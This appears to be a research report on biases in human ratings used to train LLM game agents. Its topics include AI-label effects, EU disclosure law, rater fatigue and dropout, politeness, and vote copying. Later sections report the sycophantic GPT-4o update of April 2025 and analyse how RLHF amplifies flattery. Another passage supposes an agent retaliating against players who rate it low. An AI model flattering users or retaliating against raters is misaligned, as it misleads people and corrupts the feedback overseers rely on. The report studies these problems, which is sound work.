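Jiang and colleagues asked participants to compare the two opponents labelled as AI, although the same model had played both. Eighteen of the 30 found the "rule-based" one more reliable, which is too close to an even split to show a clear preference. Twenty-six said they had punished or rewarded the "LLM" more often. These answers suggest that people form different impressions of the same agent under different labels. But the model also reacted to each participant's moves, so it did not play identically under both labels.

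*Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) collected ratings in the strategy game *StarCraft II*, which makes it look more directly relevant, but most of its data came from personas that Google's Gemini simulated. The study also had 32 real people play against a strong AI. Both groups rated the AI's fairness from 1 to 5, and some of the raters knew that its abilities were superhuman.

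| Players facing a superhuman AI | Fairness if not told | Fairness if told |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated novices and intermediates | 1.85 | 3.65 |
| Simulated experts | 1.55 | 3.45 |
| Real novices | 3.50 | 2.20 |
| Real intermediates | 4.25 | 2.67 |
| Real experts | 3.75 | 3.00 |

Telling players that the other side was an AI made it seem fairer to the simulated players and less fair to the real ones. Chua and colleagues also found that the simulated players greatly exaggerated how toxic the AI seemed. The simulated results are therefore poor evidence of how people react to disclosure.

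The real players' ratings are only suggestive, since the 32 people were split across three conditions and three skill levels, or about three or four per group. Their trust ratings did not simply follow fairness. Disclosure raised trust from 3.50 to 4.80 among novices and from 3.25 to 4.60 among experts, but lowered it from 3.75 to 3.00 among intermediates. The experiment also concerned how strong an AI was, rather than whether an opponent was an AI.

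None of these experiments had people rate the same recorded move under both labels, which would be the cleanest test. Researchers could show every rater the same saved decision, such as Rome's refusal, with the same background information. They would tell a random half that a person made it and the other half that an AI did, then ask how reasonable it was. Any reliable difference in the ratings would come from the label. The same design would work for chat messages.

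### Two routes into the training data

Telling players that the other side is an AI can change the training data by changing how they score a move. It can also change how they play, so the agent faces different situations and takes different actions. The invented figures below show both effects for an agent whose decisions players score out of five.

| | Told "human" | Told "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions made in friendly situations | 60% | 50% |
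| Average score in friendly situations | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Average score in hostile situations | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Average score overall | 3.6 | 3.2 |

Players who know they face an AI score its decisions 0.4 points lower overall. Of this gap, 0.3 points comes from scoring every decision lower. The other 0.1 arises because these players are more hostile towards the AI, and decisions in hostile situations get lower scores under either label.

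A uniform shift of 0.3 in ratings does little harm if every agent carries the same AI label. But players might, for example, resent a lie more from an AI than from a person, or assume that an AI's strange move is part of a clever plan. Training on these ratings would then favour behaviour that players forgive in an AI.

The 2019 experiment provides direct evidence that players' behaviour towards a labelled agent can change the agent. S++ tracks its expected payoff, which started at three points, the reward for mutual cooperation. This expectation fell as players defected, and it fell further when they knew they were facing a bot. The lower the expectation, the less likely S++ is to try for mutual cooperation.

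An LLM agent could learn the same lesson through its training data or its memory. For instance, if players betray CivAgent more often because it is an AI, it may learn from its reflections on past matches that treaties are worthless, and may then refuse reasonable offers. Even if players rated those refusals without bias, the data would still carry the effect of the AI label.

This second effect isn't necessarily an error. If players will know that the finished agent is an AI, it needs practice with people who treat it as one. An agent trained under a human name would learn from more trusting players and might be easy to exploit once players knew it was an AI. Similarly, a developer who wants players to enjoy playing against a known AI should care how they rate it when it is labeled as one. Removing the label's influence makes more sense when the aim is to judge the quality of a decision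 or to compare the agent with human players.

### Disguise, doubt and late disclosure

If the disguise that Wang and colleagues plan for future versions of CivAgent works, the AI label will no longer affect how players rate the agents or play with them. But in Mutzner and colleagues' experiment, 44 of the 236 participants doubted that their group was as described, even though they could not chat or see individual moves. In a long match with conversation, more players would probably become suspicious and assume that the agents they found strange were AI.

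A more honest option is to tell players that some opponents may be AI without identifying them. Everyone then gets the same warning and can refuse to take part. But players may still guess which opponents are AI, based on how the agent behaves. If they give lower ratings to agents they believe to be AI, a developer cannot tell whether the belief lowered the ratings or poor play caused both the belief and the low ratings. Asking players for their guesses after they submit ratings would help describe this problem but wouldn't solve it.

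Telling players that their opponent was an AI only after they have submitted their ratings keeps that knowledge from affecting their play or scores in that match, and lets them withdraw their data if they object. This works best in a study where each person takes part once. A regular player who has learned that an opponent was a bot will suspect everyone in the next match, including the humans. Some human players would then face hostility and accusations of being bots because of the developer's experiment.

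### Random labels and a correction

Researchers can estimate the effect of a label by assigning it at random. For each type of action, the correction is

correction = average score under "human" − average score under "AI"

and they add it to the scores that players give under the AI label. In the example above, the correction is 0.3 for both friendly and hostile situations. Because chance decides the label, it has no connection with how well the agent plays, unlike a player's guess.

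Adding 0.3 raises the AI-labelled average from 3.2 to 3.5, which still falls short of 3.6 because the mix of situations differs. Researchers can correct for this by giving friendly decisions a weight of 60/50 and hostile ones a weight of 40/50:

0.5 × 1.2 × 4.0 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 3.0 = 3.6

Weighting only works if the categories capture what matters about each situation, and it cannot supply examples that are missing entirely. If no player offers a long-term alliance to an agent they know is an AI, weighting cannot show how the agent would have handled one.

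The correction also needs a lot of data. If scores have a standard deviation of one point, estimating a difference to within 0.1 points takes about 770 independent ratings under each label, or more than 9,000 in total for six types of action. Ratings from the same player are not independent, so more would be needed in practice. The correction would also need updating as people's views of AI change.

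If labels are assigned at random, some players will be falsely told that an agent is human. A developer could avoid this by labelling every agent truthfully and falsely labelling some human players as AI. Comparing ratings of people under the two labels would still measure an effect of the label, though the effect may differ for agents. But this design would still deceive the raters, and it would expose the mislabelled players, without their knowledge, to whatever treatment an AI gets.

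### The case for concealment, and consent

There is a serious scientific case for not telling players that the other side is an AI. The label changed how people played in several experiments, and in the 2019 experiment neither 50 rounds of experience nor explicit advice removed the effect. Ratings from players who know they are facing an AI may therefore understate how well the agent behaves. In a prisoner's dilemma, lower cooperation also hurts the players, because those who cooperated more in the 2019 experiment earned more, with bots as well as with people.

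Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues point out that a machine can't ask its partner for permission to pass as human without giving itself away. They suggest that people could instead agree on a general policy that allows concealment in some settings, and they compare this to orchestras auditioning musicians behind a screen. They acknowledge that hiding a machine may conflict with respect and dignity in a way that blind auditions do not.

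The comparison with blind auditions supports hiding identities only when people know they are hidden. The jury knows about the screen and forms no false belief about who is playing. The equivalent in a game is a notice that opponents' identities are hidden. Giving a bot a human name and a made-up history goes further, because it creates a false belief. Laboratory studies sometimes deceive participants this way, but Mutzner and colleagues, for example, had ethics committee approval, obtained consent to take part and debriefed people afterwards. A game's general terms of service offer players much less protection.

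### What EU law now requires

In the European Union, whether to tell players is now a legal question as well as an ethical one. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people are clearly informed, by the start of the interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), whose content the Commission approved in July, explain how it interprets this duty. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

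Under the guidelines, interaction includes exchanging actions as well as messages, and it can take place in a virtual environment. The guidelines also cover AI agents that negotiate with people, so an LLM agent that offers treaties to human players almost certainly falls under the duty. Open-source systems are not exempt, and a company outside the EU must comply if it offers the system there.

A recent change to the Act did not postpone this duty. According to Gleiss Lutz's *Update on AI transparency in advertising*, the EU deferred only the requirement to mark AI-generated content in machine-readable form, and only until 2 December 2026 for systems on the market before August.

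An exception applies when it is obvious to a reasonably attentive person that they are dealing with an AI. It may well cover CivAgent's current agents, which players know to be AI, but not agents disguised as people. Telling players that an agent is an AI only after they have rated it would be too late, and a notice that some opponents may be AI would probably be too vague, because it doesn't tell players when they are facing one.

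The Act does not apply to AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The European Commission gives the example of a study on whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation. Researchers running such a study do not have to disclose the AI, although research ethics and data protection rules still apply. They must disclose it if the same system also serves another purpose. A separate exemption for testing before release does not cover tests in real-world conditions. A data flywheel in a public game would be unlikely to qualify for either exemption, since its agents entertain players while they collect data.

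Developers can still get ratings without an AI label by separating the players from the raters. Players would know which opponents are AI, while spectators would rate saved positions without seeing who controls each side. Under the Commission's guidelines, this disclosure duty does not cover people who see an AI's output without interacting with it, though other duties, such as marking generated content, may still apply. The spectators could be told in advance that some players are AI, so nobody would need to be deceived. Their scores would still reflect situations created by players who knew they were facing an AI, but the agent will meet the same situations after release. Spectators cannot report whether the players themselves found the agent good company or a satisfying rival, so developers have to get those ratings from people who know it is an AI.

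## Fatigue and dropout over a long series of ratings

Spectators who rate saved positions have no stake in the match, but they may have to rate hundreds of decisions in a row. A conscientious CivAgent player could also have to rate as many as 450 in one match. Over a series that long, people's answers change and some people stop answering.

### Three annotators and seven batches of tweets

One of the most detailed records of such a change comes from text labelling. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After a practice round, they worked through seven batches of about 500 tweets, each at their own pace, while the software recorded the time of every label.

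The team measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that random choices would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

k is the number of labels, and 1 again means perfect agreement. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. With five labels, that means pairs of students agreed on about 94% of tweets at first and 68% at the end. Kappa for the whole project was 0.76, which by convention counts as excellent, so that figure alone would not have shown the decline.

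Meanwhile, the average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 labels during practice to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. The rise was steady for two of the students and less clear for the third. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as "autopilot", in which an annotator repeats a label without thinking about each tweet.

The increase is modest, and careful annotators could also produce it. When tweets come in random order, some labels repeat by chance, and the average run is about

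1 / (1 − sum of the squared shares of each label)

The final dataset is 43% neutral, 42% negative and 15% positive, so in random order the average run of identical labels would be 1.6. A batch that was 55% neutral, 40% negative and 5% positive would average 1.9, even if the rater was paying attention. To allow for this, a developer can shuffle each rater's labels within a batch and check whether the runs in the original order are longer than the shuffled ones.

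Labelling speed was a poor warning sign of falling agreement. The median time per label fell from about 20 seconds during practice to under nine by the sixth batch, but most of the speed-up came well before the sharpest drop in agreement. The time between the first and last student's label for the same tweet was a better predictor. Kappa was 0.98 when all three students labelled a tweet within a minute of each other and 0.65 when the first and last labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues therefore recommend that annotators finish each batch within a short window, such as 48 hours.

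This correlation doesn't show that the delay caused the disagreement. The gaps were short in the early batches, when the students were fresh, and long in the later ones, when they had deadlines and exams. Students sitting together and talking could also explain the near-perfect agreement within the same minute, even though the software hid their labels from one another.

The study can only suggest what players might do. It followed three paid students at one university who had agreed to finish the work, whereas a bored player can quit. Players also rate decisions that affect them, and play for a while between ratings.

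### Tiredness, boredom, learning and a shifting standard

The remedy depends on why the ratings changed. A break helps a tired player but not one who finds the question dull. The table shows the traces each cause would probably leave if the server stored timestamps and sometimes showed players a decision they had already rated.

| Cause | Timestamps | Scores for a repeated decision |
|---|---|---|
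| Tiredness | Changes build up during a session and fade after a break | Differ more late in a session, in both directions |
| Boredom | Very fast answers and skipped questions, which soon return after a break | Scatter, or match only because the player always gives the same score |
| Learning | Answers speed up quickly at first, then level off | Agree as well as before, or better |
| Shifting standard | Little change in pace | Move in one direction, such as from four to three |

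Practice and carelessness can both make raters answer faster. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* (Stone, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which people report their moods or activities many times over days or weeks. Among 706 adults, response times fell by 32% in a week, with most of the drop in the first nine prompts, which looks like learning. In another study, the share of suspiciously fast answers rose from 3% to 8% over 49 questionnaires, which looks more like carelessness. The review also cites a comparison with objective measurements, which found that answers became faster but their quality changed little. A developer who deletes every quick rating would therefore lose ratings from practised raters as well as careless ones.

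A rater's standard can shift because the question comes to mean something different to them. In one experiment that Stone and colleagues describe, people set a higher bar for calling themselves anxious as they worked through an anxiety questionnaire. An extreme experience can also widen the range a rater judges against, so after an ally's betrayal, a player might give two points to a broken trade deal that would earlier have got one. People training MacGlashan and colleagues' virtual dogs changed their standard to match the dog's past behaviour. Showing a rater the same recorded decision again holds the agent's behaviour constant, so a consistent change in its score suggests that the rater's standard has shifted.

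In a live match, fatigue can also bias ratings of some kinds of action more than others. Players rate the founding of cities early, while they are fresh, and the largest wars late. If tired players score more harshly, the agent will look worse at war than it is. Showing some late-game positions at the start of a session, and some early ones at the end, would separate the effect of fatigue from that of the kind of action.

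### How many questions players will answer

There is little evidence from inside games. In *An intensive longitudinal dataset of in-game player behaviour and well-being*, Vuorre, Magnusson and colleagues (2023) worked with the developer of the game *PowerWash Simulator*. In a research edition, pop-ups briefly interrupted play to ask one question each, such as how much the player was enjoying the game. They appeared at most six times an hour, at least five minutes apart, and players could skip them. The 11,080 participants gave 726,316 answers, an average of about 66 each, including some they volunteered through the menu.

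This is good evidence that players will answer many short, well-spaced questions. But all of them had volunteered for research and had the same limit on prompts, so the data can't show what would happen with twelve prompts an hour.

In *The effects of assessment intensity on participant burden*, an experiment outside games, Hasselhorn, Ottenstein and Lischetzke (2021) randomly assigned 313 students to three or nine questionnaires a day for a week. Students assigned nine felt more burdened but did not miss a larger share of their questionnaires. Five earlier experiments on questionnaire frequency also found no effect on response rates, though one meta-analysis of mental health studies found lower rates with more questionnaires.

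In a second experiment, 282 students answered either 33 or 82 questions at a time, three times a day for two weeks. The longer questionnaire didn't lower the response rate or feel more burdensome, but students' mood ratings varied less from one occasion to the next. So answers can become less informative while the response rate stays the same. A developer should track how much each player's scores vary as well as how many scores come in. The students were paid, however, unlike most players.

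The layout of a question also affects the answers. *PowerWash Simulator* asked for a rating on a sliding scale, but many apps offer a list of possible complaints. *On Design of Problem Token Questions in Quality of Experience Surveys* (2018) reports that, in surveys about audio and video quality, phone users chose options they had to scroll to 49% less often. A list of reasons for a low rating should therefore fit on one screen, in random order. Randomising the order reduced responses to the video survey by only 1.6%.

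### The hypothesis that strain changes what raters prefer

Fatigue may make raters less careful without changing what they prefer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider a more serious possibility, that a rater's state changes the preference itself. They focus mainly on sustained strain, such as the distress of reading about abuse or self-harm for long periods, rather than ordinary tiredness. They suggest that strained raters favour replies that offer immediate, unconditional validation and delay advice.

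Nobody has yet shown this effect in preference data, and the evidence that annotation work causes strain comes mainly from content moderation rather than comparing replies. But the paper's formula for a shared bias would also cover tiredness after a long match.

In an invented example, fresh raters prefer action A to action B 70% of the time, tired raters prefer it 45% of the time, and tired raters supply 40% of the labels. The data then show

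0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 45% = 60%

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 70% preference for A gives it a score lead of log(0.70/0.30) = 0.85, while a 60% preference gives it log(0.60/0.40) = 0.41. The reward model therefore learns less than half the lead that fresh raters would have given A. B would lead only if tired raters supplied more than 80% of the labels, but even a smaller lead for A affects training. With a penalty λ of 0.5 for moving away from the starting policy, ideal training would multiply A's odds against B by 2.25 instead of 5.4.

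The pooled figure of 60% is not enough to determine what the tired raters were doing. If they had clicked at random, the figure would be 62%, almost the same, although random clicking could never put B ahead.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit to test their hypothesis. Analysts could use timestamps and rater IDs to look for preferences that drift during a session or shift for many raters at once after a run of distressing prompts. The hypothesis would be weaker if preferences stayed stable after analysts accounted for topic, model version and instruction changes.

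Such records are usually private, so the paper also describes a planned pilot study on public models. The pilot would use three training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an openly released model, collecting five replies per prompt from each stage on 200 prompts and measuring their emotional style. This would test whether the measurements work, but could not show that strained raters had caused any difference in style. Game developers could test the effect of tiredness more directly by randomly choosing whether a player sees a saved decision in the first ten minutes or after two hours.

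### Removing inconsistent raters

One response to unreliable ratings is to remove the people who give them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, using PluriHarms, a dataset of prompts that people rated for harmfulness from 0 to 100. They report that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

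The details suggest a smaller effect. The researchers simulated panels of five annotators and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Panels of consistent annotators reversed 17 verdicts compared with panels drawn from everyone, and panels of inconsistent annotators reversed 11. Those 28 reversals would be just under 19% of a set of 150 prompts, so the headline figure may combine the two comparisons. If it does, removing the inconsistent annotators reversed about 11% of verdicts.

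Even so, the choice of raters clearly matters. The more consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, so filtering would make the data stricter. Whether it would also make them more accurate depends on what "inconsistent" means:

inconsistency = variance of a person's scores within one theme / variance expected in random groups of that person's scores

This formula compares scores for different prompts on the same theme, not repeated scores for the same prompt. A person who thinks some privacy questions are dangerous and others harmless can therefore look inconsistent. So can a player who approves of refusing peace with a large army but not with a small one. Such a filter could remove the raters who pay most attention to the situation, along with real disagreement about how strict to be. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that filtering may discard valid ratings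 and that it is still unknown whether it improves reward models.

Inconsistent ratings of repeated items are better evidence of unreliability. In another dataset, one person rated the same polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100, which is hard to see as a considered opinion. But someone else gave 87 and then 54 to a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Both views are reasonable, so giving inconsistent ratings less weight is safer than deleting them.

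### Ratings can rise because critics leave

Dropout can change the average rating even if every remaining rating is careful. Suppose an agent starts with 50 satisfied players, who rate its decisions 4.4 on average, and 50 critical players, who rate them 2.6. If the critics are more likely to leave, the average will tend to rise even though the agent and each player's standard stay the same.

| | Satisfied players | Critical players | Average rating |
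|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 50 | 50 | 3.50 |
| Fourth week | 45 | 15 | 3.95 |

A developer who saw only the last column would think the agent had improved. Agreement between raters would probably rise too, because most of the people who disagreed have left. Vuorre and colleagues found that players who completed more tasks per day in *PowerWash Simulator* reported higher well-being. This correlation doesn't show who left, but it suggests that a game's heaviest users may not represent its other players.

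Comparing only players who rated the agent in both weeks gives an average of 3.95 each time, which correctly shows no change but leaves out everyone who quit. Weighting the remaining players to restore the original mix brings the average back to 3.50, as long as the critics who stayed resemble those who left. Each satisfied player then counts as 50/45 of a person and each critic as 50/15. If the angriest critics left first, the result will still be too high.

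Dropout can also bias an A/B test. Random assignment makes the two groups similar at the start, but a version that drives its critics away will get better ratings than one that keeps them. Developers should therefore compare how many players leave each version as well as the ratings from those who stay.

### Fewer prompts, repeated items and rewards

The simplest remedy is to ask less often. At *PowerWash Simulator*'s limit of six prompts an hour, a ten-hour match would yield at most 60 ratings. The server should still randomly choose which decisions to have rated, with enough from each stage of the match. A cap per session also stops a few enthusiasts from dominating the average, but it can't bring back players who have quit.

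Repeating items adds little work, but few players will see enough repeats for a developer to judge their individual reliability. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of items, with at least 20 others between an item and its repeat, and say that judging one person's reliability takes at least 15 to 20 repeats. Even 15 repeats at a rate of 8% would require about 190 ratings, nearly three times the average number of answers per player in *PowerWash Simulator*. A developer could instead pool the repeats from thousands of players to see whether ratings drift.

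For paid annotators who give enough ratings, repeats can work better than expert checks. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model an annotator who pays attention to a share η of the comparisons and guesses on the rest. The annotator's two answers to a repeated comparison then match with probability

1/2 + η × (1 − δ) / 2

where δ allows for attentive people who change their minds. If δ is 0.1, someone who pays attention 90% of the time gives matching answers to 90.5% of repeats, and someone who pays attention 60% of the time to 77%. Agreement with an expert hardly separates these two people on close calls. If attentive annotators and experts each prefer A 60% of the time, the careful annotator agrees with the expert 51.8% of the time and the careless one 51.2%.

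However, this model assumes that inattentive people guess at random. An inattentive player who gives every decision three stars would be perfectly consistent on repeated decisions. Developers should therefore also check how much a player's scores vary, and include a few decisions with an obvious answer, such as an attack that loses an army for no gain.

Pay can give annotators a reason to be careful. Liu and colleagues compare a fixed bonus for passing a consistency threshold with pay that rises steadily with measured consistency. In their model, both leave the company worse off than if it could observe effort directly. With n monitored ratings, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for the fixed bonus and 1/n for the rising pay. Going from 25 to 100 monitored ratings would cut the loss to about 42% of its original size with the fixed bonus and to 25% with the rising pay. These results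 are mathematical and assume that people weigh pay against effort, so they may not apply to players who rate for fun.

*PowerWash Simulator* gave players a cosmetic item for every 12 answers, up to five items. About 3,900 players claimed at least one, and more than half of those claimed all five, which took 60 answers. Because everyone could earn the items, the study can't show how many answers the rewards produced. Rewarding the number of answers also encourages careless clicking, while rewarding consistency alone would also reward players who always give three stars. Rewarding agreement with other players would be worse, because it would penalise honest minority opinions.

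In a game, it seems safer to give players a small reward for finishing a short, capped set of ratings, and to count "unsure" as an answer so that they don't have to invent an opinion. The reward might also keep critical players rating for longer, if they are still playing.

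## Social pressure on raters: politeness, other people's votes and flattery

Even a rested player who rates every decision may soften a score to be polite, or follow a teammate who has already voted. An agent can also earn good scores by telling players what they want to hear. The main evidence comes from studies of desktop computers, a news site and chatbots. Evidence from games with LLM agents is thin, so applying these findings to such games involves some guesswork.

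### A computer that asks about itself

People tend to judge an interviewer's performance more kindly when the interviewer asks about it than when a third party does. *Are people polite to computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) tested whether this also happens with machines. Thirty people worked with a text-based computer and then rated it, either on that same computer, on an identical one or on paper. Those who used the same computer gave higher and more uniform ratings than either other group. A second experiment, with 30 people and computers that spoke, had the same result.

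Heyselaar (2023) repeated the text version in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*. CASA, short for "Computers Are Social Actors", is the theory that people automatically apply social rules to computers. The computer taught participants 20 facts about American culture, tested them on 12 questions, told everyone they had got eight right, and praised its own teaching. Participants then rated the session on 21 adjectives, such as "competent" and "friendly". The table shows the average scores on a ten-point index.

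| | Rated on the same computer | Rated on a different computer |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 20 people | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Replication, 132 people | 5.7 | 5.7 |

The original gap is about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large, but it was measured with ten people per group. The replication's margin of error is about a third of a standard deviation either way, so it rules out an effect anywhere near the original size but not a small one.

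Heyselaar suspects that people stop being polite to a technology once it becomes familiar. Participants may instead have assumed the two computers were connected and been polite on both. Both of the replication's scores are close to the original study's same-computer score, which fits this explanation. But Dutch participants in 2022 and Stanford students in the early 1990s may use rating scales differently.

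The effect did appear with a newer device, the Amazon Echo. In the dissertation *Voice Assistants are Social Actors*, Schneider (2022) had 100 people rate an Echo aloud when the device asked them, and again on a separate PC. They rated it higher when it asked. However, they spoke one set of answers and clicked the other, so politeness may not explain the whole difference.

No published study appears to have tested whether people rate an LLM chatbot differently depending on who asks for the rating. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) predicts that people will treat chatbots socially, because chatbots are still new and give richer social cues than a desktop computer. However, *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (2026) found that people's trusting behaviour was similar with agents and humans, but their helpfulness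 and moral responses differed.

In CivAgent, an administrative bot, rather than the agent that plays Rome, asks players for ratings. This is probably better, though players may see both bots as parts of one system. The question should also avoid self-praise. If an agent explains how clever its refusal was and then asks "Was my refusal reasonable?", it encourages players to say yes out of politeness.

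Politeness probably raises low scores more than high ones, because people have more reason to soften a two than a four. If it turns an honest two into a three and leaves a four alone, it halves the difference between a bad decision and a good one. A chatty agent may also receive more politeness than a silent one, which would bias a comparison between them. A developer could measure the effect of politeness by randomly choosing whether the agent, the administrative bot or a plain form asks for the rating. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 390 players per group.

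### How an early vote changes later ones

Players who can see one another's ratings may copy them. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested this in *Social Influence Bias*, using a news site where readers voted on comments. They randomly gave some new comments an up-vote or a down-vote and left others alone. MIT News reports that the experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months. The random votes let the researchers tell whether a comment had a high score because it was good or because early votes had attracted more.

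Muchnik and colleagues found that an artificial up-vote on a comment made the next viewer 32% more likely to up-vote it. If 10 in 100 viewers would normally up-vote a comment, about 13 would do so after the artificial vote. The comment's final score was 25% higher on average. Readers corrected artificial down-votes by adding up-votes, but there was no significant change in down-votes to correct the artificial up-votes.

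One reason for the difference is that people on the site generally preferred to up-vote, and either kind of artificial vote made more of them vote. Suppose 20 readers would normally vote on a comment, 15 for it and five against, giving a score of +10. An artificial vote draws in a few more readers with the same habits, who add one point on average. A comment that started with an up-vote then finishes at +12, and one that started with a down-vote finishes at +10, the same score as with no artificial vote. No reader in this example changes their opinion, but some in the experiment apparently did, which added to the effect.

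Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, calls the result path dependence, meaning that a score depends partly on the order in which votes arrived. This could distort a game developer's comparison of two equally good agents. If the first few players happen to like one and everyone can see the totals, that agent may keep its lead.

Suppose teammates can see each other's verdicts on an AI ally's move, and each would privately approve of it half the time. If an approving first vote raises the second player's chance of approving by 32%, to 66%, and a disapproving one has no effect, the second player approves 58% of the time, a gain of eight percentage points with no improvement in the agent's play. The real effect in a game could be much larger or smaller, because teammates know each other and talk. On the news site, the effect varied with the topic and with whether readers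 saw the opinions of friends or enemies.

Copying also correlates the votes. At a correlation of 0.3, four teammates' verdicts are worth about two independent ones.

### Favours and revenge

Players only need to see votes to copy them. To take revenge for a low score, a player must also be able to find out who gave it and have a way to retaliate. A strategy game offers many ways, such as refusing a treaty or attacking a city. Two players who rate each other therefore have a reason to exchange high scores, whatever they think of each other's play.

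Such favours could make an agent look less human-like than it is, because they inflate the human scores it is compared with. Suppose honest ratings would average 4.2 out of five for people and 3.8 for the agent. If people inflate each other's scores to 4.6 and the agent is left out of the exchange, the gap doubles from 0.4 to 0.8.

Players may also return favours to the agent itself. In another of Schneider's experiments, with 66 people, participants did more optional tasks for a smart speaker that had helped them earlier. They returned the favour with work, not ratings, but a player whose capital the agent has just saved might do the same with a five. That score is fair for the rescue, but it becomes a bias if the player also gives a five to the agent's next, unrelated decision. A developer could test for this by having the agent give small gifts to randomly chosen players and comparing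 how they and other players rate its dealings with third parties.

An LLM agent could retaliate against players who give it low ratings, without anyone intending it. If the developer stores ratings in the memory the agent consults, the agent may read that Egypt's player keeps giving it low scores and treat Egypt as hostile. Removing raters' identities from that memory would prevent this.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

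The best-known case of flattery linked to user ratings comes from ChatGPT. An update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree and please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

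OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like a reply. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, so the votes were probably not the only cause.

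Adding a useful signal, such as users' votes, can change which reply scores higher. In an invented example, an honest reply scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.2 on users' votes, while a flattering reply scores 0.7 and 0.8. The honest reply leads on the main signal alone, but if the two scores are added, the flattering reply leads by 1.5 to 1.2.

| Weight on users' votes | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
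|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 1.06 | 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94 |
| 0.6 | 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 1.12 | 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 1.18 |

Neither signal changed between the rows, but at the higher weight, training would push the model towards flattery.

OpenAI's checks before release included no test for sycophancy, and they did not stop the update. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

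The A/B test was a weak safeguard because it relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the training. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users reward flattery with their votes, a model trained on those votes will also do well in a test that counts them. Meta's A/B test exposed an overoptimised model because people used it less, but flattery may keep people chatting throughout a test. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give long-term satisfaction more weight.

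### How a slight preference for agreement grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on ratings makes a model more sycophantic. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and sort the possible replies into those that agree and those that correct the user. For ideal training, their result can be written as

new odds of agreeing = old odds × M(agree) / M(correct)

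For each kind of reply, M is the average of exp(reward/λ) over the replies of that kind that the starting model would give, where λ is again the strength of the penalty for moving away from that model. Agreement becomes more common whenever M is larger for agreeing replies than for other replies.

Suppose raters prefer an agreeing reply to a correcting one 55% of the time, and all the replies of each kind are equally good. The Bradley-Terry formula then scores agreeing replies 0.20 higher than correcting ones. If the model agreed with 30% of false beliefs before training, it agrees with 39% afterwards when λ is 0.5 and with 76% when λ is 0.1. If it agreed with only 1% before training, it agrees with 1.5% afterwards when λ is 0.5.

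Raters can also prefer agreement in most comparisons even when its average reward-model score is lower than that of corrections. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies are mild and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is fawning and wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the fawning replies pull its average score about 0.1 below that of corrections. Very light training would therefore make agreement slightly rarer. With λ at 0.5, however, the odds of agreement roughly double, because training nearly eliminates the fawning replies and makes the mild ones more common.

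This fits how people reacted to a chatbot in *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025). Among those who talked to a version that complimented them and moved towards their opinion, 26 expressed scepticism, and the paper describes a comparison to a "yes man". When the chatbot shifted its opinion in a neutral tone, users could take the shift as proof that their argument was strong. Ratings may therefore discourage obvious flattery but reward flattery that users do not notice.

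Shapira and colleagues also measured how often reward models score agreement above correction. For each question with a false belief attached, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on 30–40% of the questions. Selecting the highest-scoring of several replies made the chatbot agree more often on those questions and less often on the others. So training on human preferences would reduce flattery on most of these questions. The 30–40% is uncertain, because the agreeing replies may have had a more encouraging style that itself raised their scores.

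They conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote a message also rates the reply, because that person is likely to share the mistaken belief. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are collected this way, and a CivAgent player's rating of an answer to their own proposal would be too. The study did not compare such raters with independent ones, so the conjecture is untested.

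### Which remedies have evidence

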